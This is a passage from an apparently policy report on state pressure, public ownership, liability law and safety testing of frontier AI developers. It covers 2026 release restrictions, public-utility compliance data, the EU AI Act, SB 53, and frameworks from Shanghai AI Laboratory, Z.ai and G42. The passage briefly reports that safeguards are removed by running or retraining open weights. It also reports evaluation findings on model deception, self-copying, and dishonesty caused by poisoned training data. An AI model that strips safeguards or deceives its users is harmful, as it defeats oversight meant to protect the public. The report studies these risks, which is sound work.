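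In June, by contrast, two White House offices, responsible for cybersecurity and for science, asked OpenAI to restrict the launch of GPT-5.6, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Axios described this as the first such request to an American AI company before a release. The government was already reviewing the model, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it.

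OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to about 20 government-approved companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's own evaluations had placed the model below the company's "critical" level for cyber capabilities. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* that outside experts would keep attacking the safeguards during the preview. It also said that this kind of government process should not become "the long-term default". *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) reports that the White House cleared the full launch after technical tests, and that OpenAI scheduled it for 9 July.

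The government's request added 13 days of testing before the full release. It is unclear what those days revealed, or whether OpenAI would have delayed the launch anyway. The government also chose who could use the model, which is both a safety measure and a way to keep it from foreign rivals.

Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI called its delay voluntary, while Anthropic had no choice earlier that month. TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* says the order to Anthropic came on 12 June and that the company responded by disabling Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users. According to The Cairo Review, officials believed someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, while Anthropic said the problem was limited. Neither side had a settled procedure for resolving the disagreement.

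### Whether officials' aims explain the pressure

These cases suggest that what governments press developers to do depends on officials' aims. The Pentagon wanted a model for military operations and punished a company that restricted its use, while officials worried about cyberattacks asked another company to wait. But this explanation is circular if the only evidence of officials' aims is what they did, because it would then fit any decision.

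The claim does only moderately well on a better test, which is to compare policy with aims that officials stated beforehand. Holmberg reports that President Trump began his second term by arguing that too much regulation would weaken the United States in its competition with China. Given that aim, one would expect pressure for quick releases. Yet in June 2026 he signed the order on early government access to new models, and his officials delayed GPT-5.6. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because of what the model could do, not because it had become keener on regulation. The policy seems to have changed under the same president because more dangerous models had arrived.

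Comparing presidents gives a similar result. According to the Cairo Review, President Biden's 2023 order required developers of powerful models to share their safety-test results with the government, while Trump's order made early government access voluntary. Both administrations wanted to know what new models could do before the public got them, though they differed on regulation and on how much to demand of developers.

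An administration can also have several aims at once. Axios reports that Trump's order came weeks late because of political infighting over how strict the testing scheme should be. The outcome may then depend on which department has the most influence at the time, which a developer can't easily predict from the president's speeches.

The losses of NASA's space shuttles Challenger and Columbia are harder to explain by the aims of particular officials. They happened 17 years apart, under different presidents and agency heads and with many reforms in between, but managers dismissed warnings both times. When a government has promised a result by a certain date, the pressure to deliver it can continue after the people who made the promise have left.

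The US government owned neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, so the events of 2026 are evidence about state pressure on private companies and only indirectly about state ownership. Ownership would probably strengthen that pressure in either direction. A government that controlled OpenAI could have ordered the delay in June instead of asking for it, but could just as easily have ordered an early launch.

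## When the state must regulate what it owns

A government that owns an AI developer may also have to enforce safety rules against it. If the developer skips a required test, one public body has to punish another, and any fine returns to the treasury that funds the developer. In older industries, public bodies seem to break such rules somewhat more often than private firms, and regulators seem to treat them more leniently. No similar comparison exists for AI developers.

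### Why public bodies may break more rules

In the usual theory of regulation, a firm obeys a rule when obeying costs less than the penalty it expects for breaking it. The political scientists Konisky and Teodoro argue in *When Governments Regulate Governments* that a public agency finds it harder to pay for compliance and loses less by breaking the rule. New equipment costs a public waterworks as much as a private one, but a private firm can often pass the cost on to its customers, while the public manager has to persuade politicians to raise taxes or water charges. A public agency that breaks the rule has few competitors to lose customers to, is less likely to be penalized, and is more likely to win if it appeals to a court or the legislature.

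Regulators also find it harder to punish a public agency than a private firm, though ignoring a violation does the same harm in either case. A regulator may depend on the agency's services or sympathise with its managers, and it can't credibly threaten to close the agency. Konisky and Teodoro note that the US Environmental Protection Agency could hardly shut down the Navy for polluting. They also cite the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company that fought environmental laws to build the Tellico Dam. It lost in court, but Congress then exempted the dam.

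Suppose a rule requires an AI developer to run tests that cost $20 million, and the fine for skipping them is $50 million. A private developer that sees a 50% chance of a fine expects to lose $25 million by skipping the tests, so it runs them. A public laboratory that sees a 40% chance expects to lose only $20 million. If getting the money for the tests from its ministry takes $1 million worth of effort, the laboratory is better off skipping them.

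The theory leaves out an advantage of ownership. A ministry that controls a laboratory can order the tests, pay for them and dismiss a director who refuses to run them, so it doesn't need to fine the laboratory. This works well if the ministry wants the tests, but not if the ministry itself is pushing for a quick release.

### Power plants, hospitals and waterworks

Konisky and Teodoro tested their theory on two American laws that apply to both public and private owners. For the Clean Air Act, they studied 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals from 2000 to 2011. Governments owned 11% of the plants and 18% of the hospitals. For the Safe Drinking Water Act, they studied 4,277 water utilities from 2010 to 2013. Governments owned 89% of them. The analysis adjusted for size, past violations, local incomes and several other differences.

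| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Out of compliance with the Clean Air Act | 9% more likely | Yes |
| High-priority violation of the Clean Air Act | 20% more likely | Yes |
| Health violations at water utilities | 14% more | Yes |
| Monitoring violations at water utilities | 29% more | Yes |
| Any sanction after a clean-air violation | 1% less likely | No |
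| Fine after a clean-air violation | 20% less likely | Yes |
| Formal action after a drinking-water violation | 3% less likely | No |

The percentages make the differences between public and private facilities look larger than they are. A high-priority violator is a plant or hospital that fails, often persistently, to meet its main obligations. About 5% of facilities had this status in a given year, so "20% more likely" means roughly one extra high-priority violator for every hundred public facilities. The evidence that public facilities are punished more lightly comes mainly from fines.

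The monitoring violations are the closest parallel to AI testing. A utility commits one when it takes too few water samples, analyses them badly or reports the results late. Monitoring depends almost entirely on management, whereas health violations can result from river pollution that no manager could have prevented. Public utilities did worst relative to private ones on monitoring, with about one extra violation per utility every five or six years.

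Ownership may not explain all of this. Public hospitals and utilities may serve places that private firms avoid, and the adjustments may not capture every difference. When Konisky and Teodoro added all the other large sources of air pollution, public facilities still did worse on average, but the gap was no longer statistically significant, which they attribute to the mixture of very different facilities. Wallsten and Kosec's earlier study of water utilities concluded that ownership made little difference, although Konisky and Teodoro think its detailed results broadly agree with theirs.

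According to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations*, Konisky thinks privatisation "could be a solution" but can bring other problems, such as a loss of accountability. Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, also suggest subsidies to help public bodies comply, stronger political leadership within them, and different incentives for regulators.

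The theory's account of compliance costs may apply less well to AI than its account of punishment. A town waterworks breaks rules partly because voters resist the higher bills that would pay for compliance. A national AI laboratory that ministers consider vital may have no trouble getting money for tests, in which case complying would cost it no more than it costs a company. Punishing the laboratory would probably be harder than punishing a waterworks, because a country may have only one such laboratory and the regulator may answer to the same ministers.

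### Political connections and deaths at work

Companies outside state control can also receive lenient treatment if they have political connections. Fisman and Wang (2015), in *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections*, studied workplace deaths at publicly listed Chinese companies in nine industries, including coal mining, chemicals and construction. They counted a company as connected if one of its top executives had been mayor or vice-mayor of its home city, or had held a government post of at least that rank. Their data cover 1,475 company-years between 2008 and 2013, in which 1,332 workers died.

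Connected companies had 0.084 deaths a year for every 1,000 employees, compared with 0.024 at other companies. At those rates, a company with 10,000 employees would have a death about every 14 months if it were connected and about every four years if it were not. Connected companies tended to be larger, but their death rate was still two to three times as high after Fisman and Wang adjusted for size, industry and province.

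The gap in deaths also appears within the same company, between years with and without a connected executive. This makes it unlikely that connected companies were simply in more dangerous businesses all along. But a company could have hired a former mayor when it was planning riskier work, so the comparison doesn't prove that the connection caused the deaths.

Weak inspection is probably the explanation. Among companies that gained or lost a connected executive, Fisman and Wang looked for press reports of major safety violations in years without a worker death. They found none in the years when companies were connected, but found reports in 4.6% of company-years without a connection. The numbers are small, so this difference could be due to chance. In years when workers did die, the rate was about 16% with or without a connection, so connections apparently stopped protecting a company once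 it had an accident. Over the 30 trading days after an accident, a connected company's shares also fell by as much as 9% more than an unconnected company's.

In 26 cases a company lost its political connection in the year after a fatal accident, and in 19 of them the departing executive found another senior job. The executives, who could have paid for more safety, were therefore fairly well protected from the consequences of neglecting it.

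State ownership doesn't explain the pattern. The government held larger shares in politically connected companies, but Fisman and Wang's results barely changed when they accounted for this. For AI, this suggests that a private developer run by a former minister might escape scrutiny more easily than a state-owned one whose managers lack political connections.

The Chinese government also found a partial remedy. It gave each province a ceiling for deaths at work, and from 2005 provinces began to deny promotion to safety regulators and other local officials who missed their targets. According to NBER's *The Mortality Cost of Political Connections in China* (2015), a summary of the study, these rules were associated with an 86% fall in the death rate at connected companies and a 30% fall at the others. Provinces chose when to adopt the rules, so other changes may account for some of the improvement.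 Still, the result is encouraging for state ownership because it suggests a government can make its officials enforce rules against favoured companies.

After the rules came in, connected companies also received fewer pollution fines, and Fisman and Wang suspect that the companies used their influence to avoid pollution controls instead. The rule would also be hard to copy for AI. Officials can count worker deaths every year, but poor AI testing might not lead to an accident for a decade, and a regulator who ignored it could be promoted several times in that period.

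### Suing a government laboratory

Even if regulators don't act, a private developer may face lawsuits from the people its model harms. A US government laboratory has more protection, because sovereign immunity prevents people from suing the federal government without its consent. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 gives that consent for many injuries that federal employees cause through negligence. It doesn't allow punitive damages or claims for injuries suffered abroad, so a cyberattack's victims abroad would get nothing under it.

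The Act also keeps the government immune when an official exercises a "discretionary function", roughly a judgement about public policy. In 1947 ships carrying ammonium nitrate fertiliser exploded at Texas City, killing more than 500 people. The fertiliser came from a federal programme that used government-owned plants. Victims argued that officials should have done more experiments on whether it could explode. In *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), the Supreme Court held that the decision whether to do more was discretionary, and the victims lost. Congress voted them compensation two years later.

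If courts treated AI the same way, a laboratory director who weighed an extra month of testing against an urgent national need and chose to release the model would probably be making a protected judgement. A private company's director who made the same choice could not use this defence.

The immunity does not apply when a rule leaves officials no choice. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the family of a baby who had caught polio from a vaccine sued the government, claiming that one agency had licensed the vaccine without receiving the required test data and that another had approved a batch that failed safety standards. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead because officials have no discretion to ignore a mandatory rule. A law that required a public AI laboratory to run particular tests could therefore expose the government to lawsuits whenever the laboratory skipped them, which gives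 the government a reason to keep its testing rules vague.

Winning a lawsuit against the government may not change how a government laboratory behaves, because the US Treasury pays most such awards from a general fund, not from the budget of the agency at fault. The laboratory could lose a $1 billion case and still have as much to spend the next year, unless Congress cut its budget in response.

A state-owned company may have much less protection from lawsuits than a public laboratory. In *Thacker v. Tennessee Valley Authority* (2019), a man was seriously injured when his boat hit a power line that the authority's workers were raising from a river. The Supreme Court held that the exception for discretionary functions does not cover the authority, because Congress had set it up as a corporation that people could sue. When the authority sells electricity as a private company would, it is generally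 liable as one. Congress could treat a state-owned AI company the same way, which would put the company's own funds at risk. Foreign governments also lose much of their immunity in American courts when they engage in commerce connected with the United States.

### The contractor's defence

Private developers that work for the government sometimes share its protection from liability. In 1983 a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea off Virginia, and its co-pilot drowned. His father sued the manufacturer, partly because the escape hatch opened outwards and water pressure held it shut. The resulting decision, *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), protects a military supplier from liability for a faulty design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of any dangers known to the supplier but not to the government.

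The third condition encourages a developer to report bad test results, because a developer that hides them loses the defence. It does much less to encourage testing, because a developer that never looked for a danger has nothing to report and can still claim the defence if it meets the other two conditions.

Most AI models would probably fail the first condition. Nobody can write precise specifications for everything a model should refuse to do, for the same reason that a contract can't fully specify a good search for unknown failures. The Court also said that a supplier wouldn't have this defence if the government had just ordered a stock helicopter by its model number. A developer that sells the Pentagon the same model it sells to banks is in a similar position. The defence matters more for a model that the military designs jointly with a developer.

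### Rules written with companies in mind

The European Union's AI Act defines "provider" to include public authorities that develop AI, as well as companies. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate them, including by attacking their safeguards. The Act identifies these models mainly by the computing used to train them, so a public laboratory isn't exempt merely because it sells nothing.

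The Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever owns them. The exclusion therefore covers a private defence company's systems as well as an army laboratory's. If the army also offers a system to hospitals, the Act applies to its civilian use. Most models likely to be in wide public use would stay covered, but the exclusion could remove outside scrutiny from models that a state builds for its own forces.

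Fines are a weaker threat to public bodies than to companies. For most breaches involving AI systems, the EU AI Act lets each member country decide whether, and how far, its regulators may fine its own public authorities. The European Commission fines providers of general-purpose models under a separate article that doesn't include this option. The maximum fine there is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with sales of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, while a public laboratory with no sales could be fined at most €15 million for the same offence.

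California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, has a similar gap. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but its main duties apply only to those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks. They face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Smaller developers must still publish basic information about new models and report serious safety incidents.

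A public laboratory could spend billions on an advanced model and have no revenue. Unless a court counted its government grant as revenue, it would fall below California's revenue threshold and would not need to publish a framework. A federal laboratory would probably be outside California's reach anyway, because a state generally can't regulate the federal government without permission from Congress, so the gap matters more for a laboratory that belongs to a foreign government. The gap would not exempt a large state-owned telecoms group, which has plenty of sales. Legislators could close the gap by basing the threshold on computing spending instead of revenue.

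### Washington as a shareholder

Full public ownership of a leading developer is unlikely in the United States for now. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump ruled out nationalising the leading laboratories in an interview on 28 September. Asked why the government didn't take shares in them, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

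The US government already holds shares in many companies in other industries, though the totals depend on what one counts. In February 2026, Lincicome (2026) counted 12 permanent, direct stakes in *The Conspicuous Fist of Trump’s State Corporatism*, an essay published by the Cato Institute. In late 2026, Cato gave a figure of 41 companies. *Washington’s Growing Portfolio*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, lists 30 deals worth $26.7 billion since January 2025.

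Several proposals would give the US government stakes in AI developers. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that Senator Bernie Sanders called in June 2026 for the government to take half of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Trump said he and Sanders were not "that far apart" on some economic issues. OpenAI reportedly suggested a much smaller stake of 5%, which would have been worth about $42.6 billion at the company's March valuation, according to *OpenAI proposes 5% stake for US government amid Washington pressure* (Avcioglu, 2026). A government fund would also have held 5% of rivals such as Google, Meta and Anthropic, if they agreed. The fund would probably need approval from Congress, according to a Financial Times report cited in Eastern Eye's *Why OpenAI wants the US government to own a £31.9 billion stake*.

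Others in the administration oppose the idea. In September, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said "I hope not" when asked about government stakes, according to BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes*. He didn't want the government to "get in the middle" of running the companies. Anthropic and the administration have both denied discussing a stake in that company. In late November, Trump said that legal worries, such as possible insider trading charges, had put him off buying into Nvidia.

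The Intel deal suggests what a stake in an AI developer might look like. In 2025 the government converted $11.1 billion of support for chipmaking into almost 10% of the company. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) reports that the holding is passive and brings no board seats. Fortune's *The U.S. government invested $27 billion in corporate stakes* (2026) reports that the deal also cancelled the government's rights to reclaim money and share in profits under an earlier $2.2 billion grant.

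In AI, a similar exchange of grants for shares could weaken testing. A grant can require a developer to complete certain evaluations before each payment, while an ordinary shareholder with 10% has little say over evaluations. But the government could write testing duties into the share purchase agreement. That would give it more influence over testing than it has now, when developers submit models for government tests voluntarily.

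### What a shareholding regulator gains from speed

Tad DeHaven, a Cato analyst quoted by CBS News, compares a government that owns shares in companies to a referee with a personal stake in the teams. The Straits Times' *Trump says his team will 'look into' US taking stake* reports that Trump signed the order on voluntary government testing in the same week that he said his team would look into taking shares in AI companies. If both policies were in force, a test result that delayed a model's release could also reduce the value of the government's shares.

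How much the government loses by delaying a model's release depends heavily on the size of its stake. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to hold back a model for three months of testing, which would cost the developer $4 billion in taxable profit. The delay would remove a 2% chance of an accident that does $100 billion of harm, an expected benefit of $2 billion. The federal government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, and a stake gives it a share of the rest.

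| Government's stake | Tax lost through the delay | Loss on its shares | Total loss to the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $840m | $0 | $840m |
| 5% | $840m | $158m | $998m |
| 10% | $840m | $316m | $1,156m |
| 50% | $840m | $1,580m | $2,420m |

A government that weighed these losses against the $2 billion of expected harm would order the delay if it held a 5% or 10% stake, but not if it held the 50% that Sanders proposed. The decision changes at a stake of about 37%. The government already has a financial interest in speed through taxes, and a 5% stake adds less than a fifth to it. This is a good reply to the fear that a small passive holding would corrupt the regulator.

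The reply is weaker for a developer that loses money and pays little tax, because most of what the government stands to gain is from its shares. A stake is also easier to notice than tax receipts. Stan reports Trump's claim that the Intel holding had made the government about "$60 billion". A president who has boasted about a rising share price may not welcome a safety finding that would lower it, even if the money at risk is small compared with the federal budget.

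The officials who review a model don't receive the government's dividends, so a public stake gives them no direct financial reason to approve it, but their own investments could. Fortune reports that accounts in the president's name began buying Intel shares in March 2026, months after the government took its stake. Nobody has alleged insider trading, and the White House says his assets are held in a trust managed by his children. An official who owns $1 million of a developer's shares might care more about its release date than one whose government owns 5% of the company.

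A minority stake hardly affects the use of fines. If the government owned 5% of a developer and fined it $1 billion, the treasury would receive $1 billion and the government's shares would lose about $50 million in value. If the government owned the whole company, the fine would only move public money from one account to another, so the regulator would need another penalty, such as dismissing the company's managers or stopping the release.

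A government that owned part of OpenAI alone might test Anthropic's models more strictly to help its own investment. Holding equal stakes in every leading developer, as OpenAI reportedly suggested, would remove that danger, because the government would gain little when customers moved from one developer to another. It would also share the losses if one developer's accident hurt the rest. In the earlier example of a backlash that cost five developers $10 billion each, the careless one bore only a fifth of the loss, while a government with 5% of all five would lose $2.5 billion. That would give the government a financial reason to make sure every developer tested properly, though it would also lose money from any rule that slowed the whole industry.

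### Influence beyond the shareholding

The Chinese state usually owns too little of the AI companies that Cheng and Lim examined to control them, and its average stake is close to the 5% that OpenAI suggested. By the arithmetic above, stakes of this size would give a Chinese regulator little extra reason to hurry a release.

A Chinese government golden share can carry a veto over executive appointments, which the US government's much larger stake in Intel does not. An official with such a veto could use it to make a company test more, or to remove a manager who insisted on delaying a release. Cheng and Lim's figures don't show which is more common.

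The US government can also pressure companies in which it owns no stake, as it did when it helped Nvidia's chief executive get his job back. Michael, who opposes taking stakes in AI developers, has said the government would use export controls against those that didn't cooperate, according to The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*.

Disclosure rules that cover only shareholdings would miss much of this influence, and even shareholdings can be hard to trace. Fortune found that the government's stakes in unlisted companies don't appear in any public securities filings. If the government took shares in an unlisted AI developer, outsiders might not know the terms, including whether it had any right to see safety test results.

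## What state-owned and state-backed AI developers do

Both state-linked and private developers vary widely in what they publish about testing. The clearest case of a state-backed developer delaying a release for safety is Zhipu, a Chinese company that trades abroad as Z.ai. In August 2026 it held back the weights of its model GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Overall, the public evidence doesn't show that state ties make developers test more or less.

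### How clear the state ties are

Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, comes closest to a state-owned developer. It builds the Intern models and also tests other developers' models. This classification is provisional because the laboratory's formal ownership and the size of its public budget are unclear.

Z.ai has looser state ties. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) trace the company to technology transfer from Tsinghua University, a public university in Beijing. Three of the eight contributors work for Z.ai, so this is more or less the company's own account. Business Standard's *Zhipu founder backs open-source AI as global security debate intensifies* adds that Tang Jie started the company "with state backing". Z.ai is therefore a state-backed developer, but neither source gives the state's current shareholding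 or explains what influence comes with it. The company also answers to stock-market investors, and in 2026 it announced a $4 billion share sale in Hong Kong.

G42, a technology group in Abu Dhabi, is reputed to be close to the emirate's government, but it is unclear how much of the group, if any, the state owns. Its promises are therefore weak evidence of how state ownership affects safety testing.

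A complete comparison would also include the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, the Russian bank Sber, and the Swiss institutions behind the public model Apertus. They are omitted here because their funding and testing have not been confirmed first-hand. Their omission is not evidence that they test less than the others.

### Shanghai AI Laboratory's three zones

The laboratory wrote its risk framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, and the two published version 2.0 in July 2026. According to Tse and colleagues, whose own framework is a companion to it, the framework sets two kinds of limit. A yellow line is an early warning that a model needs stronger safeguards, and a red line marks an unacceptable outcome. The red lines cover cyberattacks, biological and chemical dangers, large-scale manipulation and loss of control over the model.

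Evaluators then place each model in a zone. A model in the green zone can be released with standard precautions. One in the yellow zone needs authorisation and extra safeguards, which might include checking who its users are, filtering requests and answers, and monitoring how customers use the model. A model in the red zone calls for restrictions on its release or even on its further development.

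Evaluators choose a model's zone by considering its test scores, where people will use it and who might misuse it. Suppose a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The danger may be tolerable if the developer offers the model only to hospitals' security teams and can cut off any account, but the same score is more alarming if anyone can use the model anonymously. Choosing a zone therefore takes considerable judgement, and a laboratory under pressure to release could argue that its users are trustworthy.

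Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports the results of applying the framework to seven dangers, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception, and models that copy themselves to other machines. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. Most models were in the green zone for deception and self-copying, but some reasoning models were in the yellow zone.

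The February 2026 update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), examined 13 newer models and revised the tests for five of the seven dangers, all except biological and chemical weapons and collusion between models. The cyber tests included puzzles in which a model must break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. Models quickly solved the easy and moderately hard puzzles but consistently failed those that needed long planning or complex reverse engineering. They also tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were poor at correcting their mistakes. To test complete attacks, the researchers added 17 complex scenarios to their benchmark, which now has 32 test environments.

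In the persuasion tests, the newer reasoning models were much better than earlier ones at changing opinions. One form of training reduced these shifts in opinion by up to 62% without making the models less capable in general. More worryingly, when between 1% and 5% of the examples in a training set were bad, the model became dishonest about unrelated subjects too. When agents picked up unsafe habits by storing memories and building their own tools, safety reminders gave only superficial protection.

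Eight of the 13 models came from Chinese companies, including Z.ai and Alibaba, and five from American ones. None came from the laboratory. All 13 were available by the time testing ended on 31 January 2026, so the results could not affect their release, though they could influence how developers test their next models. The reports are good evidence that a public institute can test other developers' models and publish its findings, including possible remedies. A commercial developer has less reason to pay for that work, since its rivals would share the benefit. But the reports don't show how the laboratory tests its own Intern models before release, which a comparison of developers would need.

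The cyber results also aged quickly. Six months later, Z.ai had a model that it considered too good at hacking to release at once.

### Why Z.ai held back GLM-5.3

Z.ai released the previous model, GLM-5.2, for anyone to download on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) finished assessing it 22 days later, on 8 July, and found cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. People could already have copied GLM-5.2 by then, so it could not have been recalled even if the result had been very bad.

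On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would delay releasing the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In the meantime, selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. The company's model card, *GLM-5.3*, gives the scores below.

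| Cyber test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Anthropic's Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench (average progress towards an attack) | 24.4 | 54.4 | 78.0 | 76.5 |
| ExploitGym (successful attacks on 869 targets, up to six hours each) | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3's lead on CyberGym is too small to matter, at about 11 of the 1,507 tasks, and Z.ai ran the test only once. The change in attacking ability is much larger. GLM-5.3 succeeded against more than three times as many ExploitGym targets as its predecessor, though it remained well behind the American models.

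Both GLM models have the same base, and all the improvement came from later training. A developer that relied on its old test results because the base had not changed would have missed the improvement. Z.ai wrote that cyber capability had grown faster than it expected. Axios reports that the company had deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities, so it must have expected some improvement.

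Z.ai also added safeguards. The journalists Baptista and Chen list systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the first two and can train away the refusals. CAISI had already noted that people can get around GLM-5.2's safeguards by running the model themselves. Z.ai acknowledged that it would be unable to control how others used or modified GLM-5.3.

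Baptista and Chen quote Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI as saying that, to the best of his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before. Wagner is well placed to know, but he has a stake in the matter because Concordia wrote its November framework with Z.ai.

The delay probably cost Z.ai little income, because it gives the weights away and anyone who wanted the model sooner would have had to get it through Z.ai. The company announced at the start that the delay would last two weeks. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Z.ai wanted the time to complete safety evaluations and strengthen security. Two weeks might not have been enough if the evaluations had gone badly, and the company did not say what result would have made it wait longer.

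The model card also does not give the results of the safety evaluation or of any biological tests. Z.ai published the weights afterwards, and the card shows about 410,000 downloads in a month. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this temporary restriction with OpenAI and Anthropic's practice of limiting their most capable hacking models to organisations that register.

The two-week delay is still meaningful. The security partners tested the model before the public had it, and Z.ai admitted a danger it could have kept quiet about while advertising the same scores. Z.ai claims its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, so the delay could also have helped software makers fix some flaws before attackers had the same tool.

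State backing may have made it easier to delay a release. Tang told staff in 2026 that the company would not pursue quick profits from AI applications for the next two years, a commitment that is easier to make with patient backers. But he also wrote that the company's founding principle was that AI should serve national strategic purposes, and that real security comes from broad participation and sharing. A founder with those views might accept a short delay but still oppose keeping the weights private.

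### What Z.ai now recommends

In November 2026, Z.ai and Concordia adapted the three zones to models that anyone can download. They mainly argue that a developer should treat such a model as dangerous at a lower capability level than a model it runs itself, because the developer can't block misusers or withdraw the model once the weights are public.

Tse and colleagues say that before openly releasing a model, developers need to test the most dangerous version that someone else could make from its weights. This means retraining the model as an attacker would, for example to help with a biological weapon, and then measuring what it can do. An ordinary criminal doesn't need the skill to retrain the model, because one expert team can remove the safeguards and upload the result for everyone.

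Current defences work poorly against such attacks. Some developers try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, but researchers have restored it by retraining models on as few as ten unrelated examples. Leaving dangerous material out of the original training data works better, since a user can't easily restore knowledge the model never had. A user could still supply that knowledge, though, by giving the model a textbook.

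Tse and colleagues say a developer should stop a release in the red zone until it has evaluated the model again. In the yellow zone, it should open access gradually or restrict it to approved users. They cite GLM-5.3 as an example of gradual release but don't say which zone it was in. They also want developers to weigh how well society could cope with an attack, so the same model might become acceptable once defenders have improved their systems. A developer eager to release could easily be too optimistic about how well society would cope.

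The document gives advice to developers in general. It does not commit Z.ai to following that advice with its next model, and no regulator or auditor could hold the company to it. Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 before the advice appeared, so the way it tests its next strong model will better show whether it intends to follow the advice.

### G42's thresholds

G42 (2025) announced its Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025, as part of commitments companies made at an international summit in Seoul. It sets thresholds for help with biological weapons and for automated cyberattacks, and G42 says it evaluates models throughout their life. G42 said it might later add autonomous operation and advanced manipulation.

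According to Finance Middle East, G42 may change a model's behaviour or limit its deployment if the model approaches a threshold. The company also planned internal audits, a yearly outside review and public reports of the main findings. G42 worked on the framework with SaferAI and METR, two nonprofits that specialise in AI risk.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* includes G42's framework among 12 such policies, alongside those of Microsoft, Amazon and other private companies. G42, which has apparent state ties, has made much the same kind of public promise as these companies. METR had advised G42, so the framework's inclusion isn't an independent endorsement. G42's promise, made in early 2025, also isn't evidence that it tested any particular model properly or ever held one back.

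### What the AI Safety Index scores

The most systematic comparison of developers is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Grades run from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0 points). Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the final scores are averages.

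Only six of the 37 indicators are in the risk assessment group. They cover whether a company tested for dangerous capabilities, tried hard enough to bring them out, and ran trials to measure how much a model helps people do harm. They also cover outside testing before release, independent review of the company's evaluations, and rewards for people who report weaknesses. The other 31 cover topics such as present harms, company structure, whistleblower protection, and plans for controlling much more powerful AI.

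| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | C− |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | F | D− |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | F | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

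Z.ai is the only one of the nine companies treated here as state-backed, and it scored almost the same as Alibaba, a mainly private company in the same country. They received the same letter grade in five of the six areas, and Alibaba did slightly better in the sixth, governance. The mainly private companies range from the top of the table to the bottom. If ownership affects these scores, other differences between companies hide it.

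The Index also rewards openness directly. One indicator is whether a company answered the institute's survey. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Z.ai did, but Alibaba, DeepSeek, xAI and Mistral did not. Another indicator is whether the company endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence. Neither indicator measures testing, though a company that answers questions makes its testing easier to judge.

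The Index is also out of date for Z.ai. It found that the company had no published safety framework, but its evidence collection ended ten weeks before Z.ai delayed GLM-5.3 and five months before the company's framework with Concordia. The delay might improve Z.ai's next grade for risk assessment. The framework might help less, because it is general guidance and the reviewers had asked for Z.ai to have its own framework and governance structure.

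### The developers side by side

The table below supplements the Index with press reports and the developers' own documents. "Unknown" means that no public record has been confirmed, not that the developer did nothing.

| | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Z.ai | G42 | Alibaba | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State ties | Government-backed institute | Started with state backing; current stake unclear | Reputed; stake unclear | Mainly private | Private |
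| Published risk framework | Yes, version 2.0 in July 2026 | General guidance only, November 2026 | Yes, February 2025 | None by June 2026 | Yes |
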